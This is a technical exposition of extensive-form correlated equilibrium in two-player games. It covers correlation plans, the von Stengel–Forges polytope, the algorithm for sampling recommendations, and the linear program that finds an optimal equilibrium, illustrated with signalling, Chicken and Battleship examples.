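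In the table above, the column for r has z(L,r) + z(R,r) = 1/2 + 0 = z(∅,r), and the row for L has z(L,l) + z(L,r) = 1/4 + 1/2 = z(L,∅). Each column is a realisation plan of player 1, scaled so that its top entry is z(∅,τ) instead of 1. Dividing the column for l by its top entry, 1/2, gives player 1's average plan when player 2's strategy contains l, which is to play L with probability 1/2, always followed by T, and R otherwise.

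These equations are harder to work with than those of a single player, as Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. One can fill in a realisation plan from the top down, but an entry of a correlation plan usually has to satisfy equations in both its row and its column, and the equations can form cycles. Filling in the rows one after another may therefore violate the equations in a column.

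Independent play is the special case in which the table has rank one, meaning that all its non-zero columns are multiples of one another. If such a table has an entry for every pair, the column for τ is z(∅,τ) times the first column, because their top entries are z(∅,τ) and 1. Hence z(σ,τ) = z(σ,∅)·z(∅,τ). The first column and the first row satisfy the sequence-form equations, so they are realisation plans, and the players can produce the table by randomising separately. A recommendation then gives a player no information about the opponent, and an EFCE of this form is a Nash equilibrium.

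Rank one is not a linear condition. The tables for "always (LS, r)" and "always (R, l)" both have rank one, but their average does not, because a player 1 who reads R can infer l. Correlated play allows such averages, so linear programming suits it better than it suits Nash equilibrium.

### Which pairs of sequences are relevant

In larger trees, many entries of the full table are never needed. Two information sets, one for each player, are connected if some path from the root passes through both. A pair of sequences is relevant if at least one of them is empty, or if their last moves are made at connected information sets. The correlation plan contains only the entries for relevant pairs.

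Irrelevant pairs of sequences occur in an example game from *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020). Chance tosses a coin that both players see. Player 1 then chooses left or right, and player 2 chooses left or right without knowing player 1's choice. Each player has one information set after heads and one after tails. No path passes through both player 1's heads set and player 2's tails set, so player 1's "left after heads" and player 2's "left after tails" form an irrelevant pair. Of the 25 pairs of sequences, nine contain the empty sequence, eight combine sequences from the same side of the coin, and the remaining eight are irrelevant. The correlation plan has one entry for each of the 17 relevant pairs.

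The eight entries can be left out without loss, because a player 1 who has seen heads does not care what player 2 would have done after tails. The same argument works in every tree. When player 1 considers a deviation at h, the only sequences of player 2 that matter are those that lead to leaves beyond h. If such a sequence is not empty, its last move lies on a path that also passes through h, so it forms a relevant pair with any sequence of player 1 that ends with a move at h.

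A pair of moves can be relevant even if the players could not make both in the same play. In the small tree, R ends the game before player 2 can choose l. The pair (R, l) is still relevant, because player 1 chooses R at a node on the path to player 2's information set, and l deters player 1 from choosing L at that node.

The equations also work if one keeps only the relevant pairs. If h is connected to player 2's information set k, then so is any earlier information set h′ where player 1 made a move of σ_h. Since h and k are connected, some path contains a node of each. With perfect recall, the path to the node of h passes through h′. If the node of k comes after the node of h, the path to it also passes through h′. If it comes before, both it and a node of h′ lie on the path to the node of h. Therefore, if the entries on the left-hand side of an equation are present, so is the entry on the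 right. The left-hand entries are either all relevant or all irrelevant, because they involve moves at the same information set.

A correlation plan discards some information about μ. In the coin game, the mediator could draw one pair of moves and recommend it whether the coin lands heads or tails, or make a separate draw for each side. Both methods give the same 17 entries. These entries determine all the payoffs from obeying and deviating, so either both distributions are EFCEs or neither is. The incentive constraints of an NFCE can depend on information that z does not contain, because a player who reads a whole strategy learns the recommendations at all of their information sets together.

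### How long a correlation plan is

A player has no more sequences than the tree has nodes, so the number of variables is at most the square of the number of nodes. In the earlier game with 20 parallel information sets, player 1 has 41 sequences and player 2 has 21. All 861 pairs are relevant because player 2's opening move lies on every path. The game's normal form has more than a million rows and 20 columns, or about 21 million cells.

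Keeping only the relevant pairs reduces the number of entries more in some games than in others. Farina, Celli and colleagues counted the pairs for the first two players in several three-player games. In 12-card Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, just over half of the pairs were relevant. In the bidding game Goofspiel, with three cards per player, each player had 1,630 sequences, which makes about 2.7 million pairs. Only about 20,000 of those were relevant, but that was still 15 times the number of leaves.

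The plan can still be long. Farina and Sandholm report 36 million relevant pairs for two-player Goofspiel with five cards each. The players have about 1.4 million sequences between them, so fewer than one pair in ten thousand is relevant.

### The polytopes Ξ and V

The correlation plans of a game form a set called Ξ. If the mediator always draws the same pair of reduced strategies, every entry of the correlation plan z is 0 or 1. Any other distribution μ is a weighted average over such pairs, and its correlation plan is the same weighted average of their correlation plans. Ξ is therefore a polytope whose vertices are the correlation plans of the individual pairs.

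By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in N-dimensional space that is an average of some set of points is also an average of at most N + 1 of them. So in the game with 861 entries, the mediator never needs to randomise over more than 862 pairs of strategies, however many the original μ used. Cheval and colleagues rely on a short representation of this kind for optimal EFCEs in games with chance moves and any number of players.

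Describing Ξ by its vertices still means listing exponentially many of them, but the row and column equations suggest a much shorter description. Let V be the set of non-negative vectors, indexed by relevant pairs, that satisfy z(∅,∅) = 1 and the equations in every row and column. Later authors call V the von Stengel–Forges polytope. It is defined by z(∅,∅) = 1 and at most one equation for each pair of an information set of one player and a sequence of the other. For the game with 20 parallel information sets, this gives a bound of 20·21 + 1·41 + 1 = 462 equations.

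Ξ is always contained in V. The derivation of V's constraints assumes only perfect recall and applies to any distribution μ, so every correlation plan satisfies them, whether or not the game has chance moves.

The reverse inclusion holds if every table that satisfies the constraints is produced by some μ. For a single player, every solution of the sequence-form equations is the realisation plan of some mixed strategy, but for two players, the analogous result holds only in some games. Farina and Sandholm proved that V equals Ξ exactly when every vertex of V consists of zeros and ones.

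One direction is immediate, because the vertices of Ξ consist of zeros and ones. For the other, it is enough to show that any zero-one vector z in V is the table of a pure pair. The first column of z is a zero-one realisation plan, so it describes a reduced strategy p. The first row likewise describes a strategy q. The equations and non-negativity imply that z(σ,τ) is at most z(σ,∅) and at most z(∅,τ), so it is zero unless p contains σ and q contains τ. If they do, then z(σ,∅) = 1, and we can follow the moves of τ along row σ from this entry. At each information set, the entries for moves outside q are zero, so the entry for the move in q is 1, and therefore z(σ,τ) = 1. If all vertices of V are tables of pure pairs, then every point of V is a weighted average of such tables and belongs to Ξ.

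### A consistent table that no mediator can produce

V can be strictly larger than Ξ. In the signalling game, a good or bad student sends X or Y, and a professor who sees only the signal accepts or refuses. Some path passes through each of the student's two information sets and each of the professor's two, so all pairs are relevant. Consider this table:

| | ∅ | Accept X | Refuse X | Accept Y | Refuse Y |
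|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good student sends X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Good student sends Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bad student sends X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bad student sends Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table satisfies all the equations, so it is in V. In each row, the two entries for signal X add up to the first entry, as do the two for signal Y. In each column, the two entries for the good student add up to the top entry, as do the two for the bad student.

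Suppose that some μ produces it. Then no pair of strategies that μ draws with positive probability can use a zero entry.

- If the good student sends X, the zeros in that row force the professor to accept both signals. A bad student cannot send X, because "bad student sends X" never occurs with "accept Y". Nor can a bad student send Y, because "bad student sends Y" never occurs with "accept X".
- If the good student sends Y, the professor must refuse both signals. A bad student cannot send X because of the zero under "refuse X", and cannot send Y because of the zero under "refuse Y".

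No pair of strategies fits the table, so no mixture of pairs produces it.

The contradiction is easy to miss because it appears only when all four envelopes are considered together. Each table entry concerns one of the student's envelopes and one of the professor's, and the table gives a valid joint distribution for every such pair. A mediator who seals all four envelopes before the game must draw their contents from a single joint distribution that matches all of these pairwise ones. A mediator who knew the student's type and signal before advising the professor could use only the part of the table that applied.

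The table is also a vertex of V, which illustrates the criterion of Farina and Sandholm. If it were an average of two other points of V, both points would have zeros wherever the table does. Let a be the probability that the good student sends X in one of these points. The zeros and the equations then imply that "accept X" and "accept Y" also have probability a, and therefore so does "bad student sends X". But the bad student sends X exactly when the professor refuses Y, which has probability 1 − a. So a = 1/2, which determines the rest of the table.

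Physicists know the same pattern from quantum mechanics. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2016) discusses it through the CHSH game, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Chance deals each of two players a 0 or a 1, independently and with equal probability. Each player sees only their own number and answers with 0 or 1. If both hold a 1, they each get 1 point for giving different answers. Otherwise, they each get 1 point for giving the same answer. Any fixed pair of strategies fails in at least one of the four cases, so no mediator with sealed envelopes can secure more than 3/4 of a point on average. With its labels changed, the table above gives winning answers in all four cases. The paper calls such advice belief-invariant, because it reveals nothing to a player about the other's number, but not local,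 because the players cannot reproduce it from a random draw made in advance.

This game shows that optimising over V can give the wrong value when V does not equal Ξ. The best point of V gives each player a payoff of 1. The incentive constraints do not exclude this point, because 1 is the highest possible payoff and so neither player can gain by deviating. A linear program over V would therefore return a total payoff of 2, although the best EFCE has a total of 1.5. Since V contains Ξ, the optimum over V is still an upper bound.

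Both counterexamples have chance moves that at least one player does not fully observe. Von Stengel and Forges proved that V equals Ξ in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial number of constraints describes the EFCEs of every two-player game with perfect recall and chance moves, so adding constraints to V cannot solve the problem in general.

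## Why are these constraints enough with two players and no chance moves?

Theorem 3.9 of *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* states that V equals Ξ in any two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. Since V contains Ξ in every game, the proof only has to find, for each table z in V, a distribution μ on pairs of reduced strategies that produces z.

Von Stengel and Forges proved this with an algorithm that takes z and draws a random pair (p,q), one move at a time. The distribution μ assigns each pair the probability that the algorithm draws it. Farina and Sandholm later proved the same equality by showing that every vertex of V has only zeros and ones as entries.

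### Drawing a pair of strategies from the table

A single player can turn a realisation plan x into a strategy by choosing move c at information set h with probability x(σ_h c)/x(σ_h). With two players, the draw for player 1 must also depend on what the algorithm has already drawn for player 2. Each column of z is a scaled realisation plan of player 1, so the algorithm uses the same fraction within a suitable column τ:

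Pr(c) = z(σ_h c, τ) / z(σ_h, τ).

These probabilities add up to one because of the column equation for h. At an information set k of player 2, the algorithm uses a row σ instead and draws move d with probability z(σ, τ_k d)/z(σ, τ_k).

The column τ, called the reference sequence of h, consists of the moves that the algorithm has already drawn for player 2 at information sets that precede h. One information set precedes another if some path from the root passes through the first and later through the second.

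Call an information set pending if the moves drawn so far for its owner leave it reachable and the algorithm has not yet drawn a move there. The algorithm repeats three steps until no information set is pending:

1. Choose a pending information set that no other pending information set precedes.
2. Find its reference sequence.
3. Draw a move with the probabilities above.

When the algorithm finishes, each player has one move at every information set that their own moves leave reachable, which is a reduced strategy. The algorithm makes at most one draw per information set, so a mediator who has z never needs to write down μ. In the earlier game with 20 parallel information sets, 21 draws are enough. The algorithm first draws player 2's opening move, then uses it as the reference sequence when drawing each of player 1's 20 replies. The resulting μ may give positive probability to all of the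 roughly 21 million pairs of strategies.

### A game in which player 1 chooses the type

Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the algorithm with a variant of the signalling game. Player 1, the student, now chooses the type G (good) or B (bad) that chance chose before, and then sends X or Y. Player 2, the professor, still sees only the signal. Write X_G for sending X as a good student, l_X for accepting after X and r_X for refusing after X, and similarly for the other moves. Consider this table:

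| | ∅ | l_X | r_X | l_Y | r_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| G | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| G, X_G | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| G, Y_G | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, X_B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, Y_B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each entry in the last four rows is half the corresponding entry in the table that no mediator could produce when chance chose the type. A mediator can now produce these rows, and the algorithm might run as follows.

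- At the root, the algorithm draws G with probability z(G,∅)/z(∅,∅) = 1/2. Suppose it does.
- No information set of the professor precedes the good student's, so the reference sequence there is empty. The algorithm draws X_G with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Suppose it does.
- The professor's two information sets are now pending. The root and the good student's information set precede both of them, so both have the reference sequence (G, X_G). The algorithm draws l_X with probability (1/4)/(1/4) = 1, and then l_Y, also with probability 1.

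The algorithm therefore draws each of four pairs, made up of a student strategy and a professor strategy, with probability 1/4: (G, X_G) with (l_X, l_Y), (G, Y_G) with (r_X, r_Y), (B, X_B) with (l_X, r_Y), and (B, Y_B) with (r_X, l_Y). Together, these pairs give every entry of the table.

The draw of l_Y is needed even though a student who follows G and X_G never sends Y, because the student's incentive constraints depend on how the professor would answer Y when the mediator has recommended X_G. For the same reason, X_G belongs to the reference sequence even though it leads away from the professor's information set for Y. The good student's information set still precedes the professor's through the move Y_G.

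The student's own move G rules out the bad student's information set, so the algorithm draws no signal there. When chance chose the type, the student needed a signal for each type. If the algorithm then drew X_G and Y_B, it would have no single row to use for the professor's reply to X, because the professor accepts X with certainty in the row for X_G and refuses it in the row for Y_B.

The same difficulty can arise without chance moves if the mediator has to use full strategies, as in an agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE). The student's strategy then includes a signal for the type the student did not choose. Von Stengel and Forges left open how hard it is to find the best AFCE in two-player games without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues have since proved that deciding whether some AFCE reaches a given total payoff is NP-complete in these games.

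### Why the algorithm always has a next information set

The algorithm needs a pending information set that no other pending information set precedes. Lemma 3.3 of the 2008 paper rules out the simplest obstacle, in which an information set h of player 1 and an information set k of player 2 precede each other.

Suppose one path passes through h and then k, and another through k and then h. The paths must part before either reaches h or k, because otherwise some path would pass through the same information set twice, which perfect recall excludes. Since there are no chance moves, one of the players moves at the node where they part. If it is player 1, then player 1 makes different moves there on the way to the two nodes of h. With perfect recall, player 1 could tell these nodes apart, so they could not be in the same information set. If it is player 2, the same argument applies to the two nodes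 of k.

A chance move at that node would avoid the contradiction. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, give an example in which a coin toss decides which player moves first, and each player then has to guess whether they were first. Each player has one information set, and each set precedes the other, so the algorithm could not start. V still equals Ξ, because with one information set per player the entries for pairs of moves already form a joint distribution on strategies. The algorithm relies on the lemma, but the theorem's conclusion can still hold in a game that violates the lemma.

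Even without chance moves, longer cycles are possible. Suppose player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 then chooses c or d without seeing player 1's choice. Each player then moves once more, in an order that depends on both choices:

| First choices | Moves next | Moves last |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | player 1 at h | player 2 at k |
| b, c | player 2 at k | player 1 at h′ |
| b, d | player 1 at h′ | player 2 at k′ |
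| a, d | player 2 at k′ | player 1 at h |

Each player remembers their own first choice but learns nothing about the other's moves. The game has perfect recall, yet h precedes k, k precedes h′, h′ precedes k′, and k′ precedes h.

This game is not exactly timeable. Jakobsen and colleagues call a game exactly timeable if one can assign a time to every node so that each node comes at least one unit after its parent and all nodes in an information set have the same time. They prove that a game is exactly timeable if and only if merging each information set into a single point leaves a graph without directed cycles. In a timeable game, the algorithm can process the information sets in order of time. Theorem 3.9 also covers games that are not timeable, although Jakobsen and colleagues argue that such games cannot model any real situation in which players have a sense of time, because the time of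 a move would reveal something the player is not supposed to know.

The four-set cycle does not stop the algorithm, because the algorithm draws the first two choices before it reaches the cycle. If it draws a and c, for example, h′ and k′ are no longer reachable by their owners' moves, so only h and k are pending, and h precedes k.

The same thing happens in every game that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Suppose some pending information sets formed a cycle. Two information sets of the same player cannot both be pending if one precedes the other, because the algorithm must draw a move at the earlier one before the later one becomes pending. The cycle therefore alternates between the players. Take a path for each link in the cycle, and let w be the node where these paths first split.

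By Lemma 3.3, the cycle has at least four information sets, so it contains at least two of each player's. None of these information sets can have a node at or above w on one of these paths. Such a node would be on all the paths, and so on the same path as another of that player's information sets in the cycle. One of the two sets would then precede the other.

Now suppose w belongs to player 1. All of player 1's information sets in the cycle lie below w and are reachable under the moves drawn so far, so they all require the same move at w. Every path in the cycle passes through one of these information sets, so every path takes that move. The paths therefore do not part at w, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for player 2.

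*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, also uses Lemma 3.3, to compute the highest payoff that a player can guarantee with a pure strategy. The method first gives the opponent perfect information, which does not help the opponent against a pure strategy. Without chance moves, two pure strategies produce a single path. The opponent visits each information set on that path at most once, and so could have made the same moves without the extra information.

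Hansen and colleagues then work backwards through the tree. At each of the player's information sets, they choose the move whose worst result across the nodes of the set is best. They use the lemma to show that this recursion always ends. The method takes time proportional to the size of the tree, whereas Blair and colleagues had proved that the same problem is NP-hard for games with chance moves.

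### Why there is only one reference sequence

The fraction for player 1's move requires a single column, so the moves already drawn for player 2 at information sets that precede h must form one sequence, and Lemma 3.4 shows that they do.

Let k and k′ be two information sets of player 2 that both precede h and can still be reached given the moves drawn for player 2. Choose a path to h through k and a path to h through k′. If either path passes through both k and k′, then by perfect recall the sequence leading to the later one includes the move at the earlier one, as required.

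Otherwise, the paths split at some node above both k and k′. That node must belong to player 2, because player 1 would remember making different moves there and could distinguish the two nodes of h. Different moves at that node lead to k and k′, and the algorithm has drawn only one of them, so k and k′ cannot both be reachable.

The lemma also ensures that the table has the entries the algorithm needs. If the reference sequence τ is not empty, its last move is at an information set that precedes h, so the pair (σ_h c, τ) is relevant.

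Farina and colleagues prove a related restriction on these games. Suppose that player 1 has two information sets with the same preceding sequence σ, that player 2 has two with the same preceding sequence τ, and that (σ,τ) is a relevant pair. Then the four sets cannot be split into two connected pairs, each with one set from each player. Such a split is possible in the signalling game with chance, where the good student's set is connected to the professor's set for X, and the bad student's to the professor's set for Y.

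They use this restriction to fill in a table step by step instead of drawing strategies from one. In their example, player 1 has one information set with two moves, and player 2 has two parallel information sets. They choose the first column, split each of its lower entries along its row at both of player 2's sets, and add up the columns to obtain the top row. The equations in the top row then hold automatically. Starting with the top row would not work, because entries filled in independently for player 2's two information sets could imply different totals for the same row.

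### Why the draws reproduce the table

Let Pr(σ,τ) be the probability that the algorithm draws a p that contains σ and a q that contains τ. We still have to show that Pr(σ,τ) = z(σ,τ) for every relevant pair (σ,τ). If both sequences are empty, both sides equal 1.

For any other pair, take whichever of the last moves of σ and τ is at the later information set, or the only last move if one sequence is empty. Suppose this is move c of player 1 at h, so that σ = σ_h c. Every move in τ is then at an information set that precedes h, so the algorithm has already determined whether q contains τ when it draws a move at h. If q contains τ, the reference sequence of h extends τ if some information set of player 2 comes directly after τ and precedes h, and equals τ otherwise. This condition depends only on the tree.

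**The reference sequence equals τ.** The algorithm draws c with the probability given by the column τ, so

Pr(σ_h c, τ) = Pr(σ_h, τ) · z(σ_h c, τ)/z(σ_h, τ).

If the claim holds for the shorter pair (σ_h, τ), the first factor cancels the denominator and leaves z(σ_h c, τ). If z(σ_h, τ) is zero, the algorithm never uses this fraction, and the column equation and non-negativity make z(σ_h c, τ) zero as well.

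**The reference sequence continues beyond τ.** By Lemma 3.4, there is exactly one information set k of player 2 that comes directly after τ and precedes h. Whenever q contains τ, the algorithm draws one of the moves d at k. If the claim holds for the longer pairs (σ, τd), then

Pr(σ,τ) = Σ_d Pr(σ, τd) = Σ_d z(σ, τd) = z(σ,τ),

where the last step is the row equation for k.

The second case matters because reference sequences can become shorter as the game goes on. Suppose player 2 first chooses A or B and, after A, also chooses e or f. Player 1 then chooses S or T without seeing player 2's moves. If player 2 chose B and player 1 chose S, player 1 learns about B and then chooses U or V.

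Suppose the algorithm draws A and e for player 2. Both of player 2's information sets precede player 1's first one, so the reference sequence there is Ae, and the algorithm draws S with probability z(S, Ae)/z(∅, Ae). If it draws S, it must also draw U or V at player 1's second information set, in case player 2 disobeys and plays B. Only player 2's opening choice precedes that set, so the reference sequence there is A, and the algorithm draws U with probability z(SU, A)/z(S, A).

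The algorithm could not have kept e in the reference sequence. No path contains both the choice between e and f and the choice between U and V, so (SU, Ae) is not a relevant pair and z has no entry for it. But the algorithm drew S using the longer sequence, so the proof must show that it draws S and A together with probability z(S, A). This follows from the row equation z(S, Ae) + z(S, Af) = z(S, A), which adds the probabilities for e and f.

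Applying the two cases repeatedly leads back to (∅,∅). The second case extends τ until it equals the reference sequence, and the first then removes the move at h, leaving only moves at information sets that precede h. This process could go on forever only by going around a cycle of information sets. As before, consider the node w where the paths in such a cycle first part. The process removes only moves at information sets in the cycle, and w lies above all of these, so the move at w always stays in the pair. All the paths would then have to take that move, which contradicts their parting at w.

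## How does one linear program find the best equilibrium?

The equations for V describe everything a mediator can recommend, but players may profit from disobeying. To find the best EFCE, we add linear constraints that make obeying optimal for each player, then maximise the objective over the remaining tables.

A small game is enough to show every part of the program. Player 1 first chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and pays 5 to each player. After In, both players choose C or D at the same time, with the payoffs of the earlier game of Chicken (C is to yield, D is to drive on):

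| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 plays D | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 has two information sets, h₀ at the root and h₁ after In, and player 2 has one, k. Player 1's sequences are ∅, Out, In, InC and InD, and player 2's are ∅, C and D. All 15 sequence pairs are relevant.

If the players had to obey, the mediator would always recommend In and then C to both, for a total of 12. But either player could then switch to D and get 7 instead of 6. The best EFCE has a total of 10.5 and the following correlation plan:

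| | ∅ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| InC | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| InD | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

### The payoff from obeying

For each sequence σ of player 1, let u(σ) be the part of player 1's expected payoff that comes from the leaves player 1 reaches by making all the moves in σ, and possibly more moves after them. Some of these leaves have σ itself as player 1's sequence, and the others lie beyond a further move. This gives the recursion

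u(σ) = Σ_τ a(σ,τ)·z(σ,τ) + Σ u(σd),

where a(σ,τ) is player 1's payoff as before, and the second sum runs over the moves d at all information sets that come directly after σ.

In the example, u(InC) = 6·(1/2) + 2·(1/4) = 3.5 and u(InD) = 7·(1/4) + 0·0 = 1.75. No leaf has In as player 1's whole sequence, so u(In) = 3.5 + 1.75 = 5.25. The mediator never recommends Out, so u(Out) = 0 and player 1's total expected payoff is u(∅) = 5.25.

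These values are not conditional on the recommendation. After reading C, player 1 expects 3.5/(3/4), or about 4.67. Leaving out the division keeps u linear in z and does not affect comparisons between obeying and disobeying, because both sides would have the same divisor.

### The payoff from disobeying

Suppose player 1 reaches h, reads the recommendation c, and considers deviating. The moves in σ = σ_h c are everything player 1 has learned from the mediator, so row σ of the table gives the probabilities of player 2's sequences, again without the division. Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, describe these entries as an unnormalised posterior, meaning the deviator's updated beliefs before they are scaled to sum to 1.

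Player 1 gets no more recommendations after deviating, so row σ stays in use for the rest of the game. Let v(h′,σ) be the best payoff player 1 can secure from information set h′ onwards against this row, where h′ is either h or a later information set of player 1. For every move d at h′, the program requires

v(h′,σ) ≥ Σ_τ a(σ_h′ d, τ)·z(σ,τ) + Σ v(h″,σ),

where the second sum runs over the information sets h″ that come directly after σ_h′ d. Two different sequences of player 1 appear in the first sum. The payoffs depend on the moves player 1 actually makes, σ_h′ d, while the probabilities depend on the moves the mediator recommended, σ.

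The inequalities express backward induction, as in the linear program for zero-sum games. The smallest numbers that satisfy them all are the deviator's true best payoffs.

One equation per recommendation then connects the two recursions:

v(h, σ_h c) = u(σ_h c).

The inequalities allow v to be larger than the true best payoff but never smaller. The equation can therefore hold if and only if the best payoff from deviating is at most the payoff from obeying, which is the incentive constraint.

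The table passes this test for every recommendation that the mediator makes:

| Player and recommendation | Obeying | Best payoff from each alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, In | 5.25 | Out: 5 |
| | | In, ignoring later advice: 5.25 |
| Player 1, C | 3.5 | D: 3.5 |
| Player 1, D | 1.75 | C: 1.5 |
| Player 2, C | 3.5 | D: 3.5 |
| Player 2, D | 1.75 | C: 1.5 |

For the second alternative to In, player 1 chooses between 6·(3/4) + 2·(1/4) = 5 from C and 7·(3/4) = 5.25 from D. Both values use the row for In because player 1 has not opened the envelope at h₁.

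Out never occurs as a recommendation, so its row consists of zeros and all its constraints hold with v = 0.

The recursion also covers a player who makes the recommended move at h but ignores later recommendations. Ling and Fang leave this case out and compare obedience only with the other moves at h. They can do so because the incentive constraints at player 1's next information sets already make it unprofitable to ignore the recommendations there.

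### Why a few inequalities cover so many deviations

A direct approach would write one inequality for each plan a deviator could follow, and there can be exponentially many. Suppose player 1 makes an opening move, then sees one of 20 signals and replies with one of two moves. After deviating at the start, player 1 has 2^20 plans for the replies. The recursion covers them with 20 values of v and 40 inequalities for each recommended opening move, plus the inequalities at the opening itself. The choice after one signal does not limit the choices after the others, so the recursion can find the best reply to each signal separately and add up the results.

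*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* derives the same constraints from duality. For a fixed table z, finding the best deviation is a linear program over the deviator's realisation plans. Its dual variables are the values v, one for each of the deviator's information sets. Replacing the maximisation with its dual gives the program of von Stengel and Forges, apart from notation. The paper also uses the saddle-point problem from before this replacement as the starting point for faster algorithms.

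### The complete program

Let b(σ,τ) be player 2's payoff. Player 2's values u(τ) and v(k′,τ) satisfy the same recursions, with columns of z in place of rows. The program is to maximise

Σ [a(σ,τ) + b(σ,τ)]·z(σ,τ)

subject to

- z ≥ 0, z(∅,∅) = 1 and the sequence-form equations in every row and column;
- the equation for u(σ), for every sequence σ of player 1;
- the inequality for v(h′,σ_h c), for every information set h of player 1, every move c at h, every h′ that is h or comes after it, and every move at h′;
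- v(h,σ_h c) = u(σ_h c), for every h and c;
- the last three sets of constraints for player 2.

Theorem 1.1 of *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* states that a polynomial number of linear equations and inequalities describes the EFCEs of any two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. The program above has this form. The constraints in the first item allow exactly the tables that a mediator can produce, by the theorem that V equals Ξ, and the other constraints narrow these to the tables whose recommendations the players will obey. The program always has a solution because every finite game has an EFCE.

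If the players have S₁ and S₂ sequences, there are at most S₁·S₂ entries in z and S₁ + S₂ values of u. Each inequality for v pairs a recommended move with a move the same player could make instead or later, so there are at most S₁² + S₂² of these inequalities. The same bound applies to the number of values of v. Since S₁ and S₂ are at most the number of nodes in the tree, the program's size grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes, and an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

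In the example, the program has 31 variables: 15 entries of z, eight values of u and eight of v. It has 26 equations and 16 inequalities, not counting the requirement that z is non-negative. The normal form is much smaller here, because player 1 has three reduced strategies and player 2 has two, which gives only six joint probabilities. In games with many parallel information sets, the normal form is larger than the program.

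Even quadratic growth can make the correlation plan very large in practice. Ling and Fang mention a version of Battleship on a grid of only 3 × 2 squares whose correlation plan has more than 100 million entries.

The program's solution is a table, which the mediator turns into envelopes using the drawing algorithm of von Stengel and Forges. In the example, the algorithm draws In with certainty, then C for player 1 with probability 3/4. If player 1's draw is C, the algorithm draws C for player 2 with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If player 1's draw is D, it always draws C for player 2.

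### Why 10.5 is the best possible total

Two of the incentive constraints are enough to prove that no EFCE does better. A player 1 who reads C must not gain by switching to D, so

6·z(InC,C) + 2·z(InC,D) ≥ 7·z(InC,C), which means z(InC,C) ≤ 2·z(InC,D).

For player 2, the same argument gives z(InC,C) ≤ 2·z(InD,C). Averaging the two inequalities gives

z(InC,C) ≤ z(InC,D) + z(InD,C).

The outcome (C,C), with a total of 12, can therefore occur in at most half of the plays that begin with In. The other outcomes after In have a total of at most 9, so the average after In is at most (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5. Out has a total of 10, so playing it some of the time can only lower this maximum.

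The mediator can also maximise any other linear function of z. In the EFCE that is best for player 1, the mediator recommends In and D to player 1 and C to player 2, which gives payoffs of 7 and 2. To maximise the smaller of the two payoffs, the mediator adds a variable t, requires each player's expected payoff to be at least t, and maximises t. In the example, this gives the same table as before, with 5.25 for each player, because the payoffs total at most 10.5 and so cannot both exceed 5.25.

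Farina and colleagues point out that the payoff pairs of all EFCEs form a polytope, because expected payoffs are linear in z. Changing the weights on the two players' payoffs lets us find the corners of this polytope that represent the best trade-offs between them.

### What the sealed envelopes add in this game

If player 1 learns the whole strategy in advance, as in an NFCE, the best total is only 10. Consider a player 1 who hears "In, then C" before the game. Out pays 5 with certainty, so choosing In is worthwhile only if

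6·z(InC,C) + 2·z(InC,D) ≥ 5·[z(InC,C) + z(InC,D)], which means z(InC,C) ≥ 3·z(InC,D).

But player 1 must also prefer C to D, and this again requires z(InC,C) ≤ 2·z(InC,D). Both conditions can hold only if the two probabilities are zero, so no NFCE recommends "In, then C". If player 1 plays In, it must be with D, and the total is then at most 9. The mediator does best to recommend Out and put D in player 2's envelope, so that player 1 would get at most 2 by disobeying and playing In.

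In the best EFCE, player 1 must decide whether to play In before seeing the next recommendation. That recommendation is C with probability 3/4, worth about 4.67, or D with probability 1/4, worth 7. The average is 5.25, which is better than Out. If the recommendation turns out to be C, player 1 would rather have chosen Out but can no longer do so.

Similar devices appear in the best EFCEs of larger games. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* analyses a small Battleship game in which each player hides one ship on a board of three squares and gets up to two shots. A player gains 1 for sinking the other ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk. In the best Nash equilibrium, both ships survive with probability 1/9 and the players' total payoff is −8/9. The best EFCE raises these to 5/18 and −13/18.

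The mediator achieves this by usually recommending that player 1 miss on purpose with the first shot. If player 1 shot at one of the other two squares instead, they would have almost an even chance of winning at once. But if that shot missed, player 2 would open the envelope for an unexpected shot, which contains the square where the mediator told player 1 to hide the ship. Since players lose more from being hit than they gain from hitting, this risk is enough to make player 1 obey.

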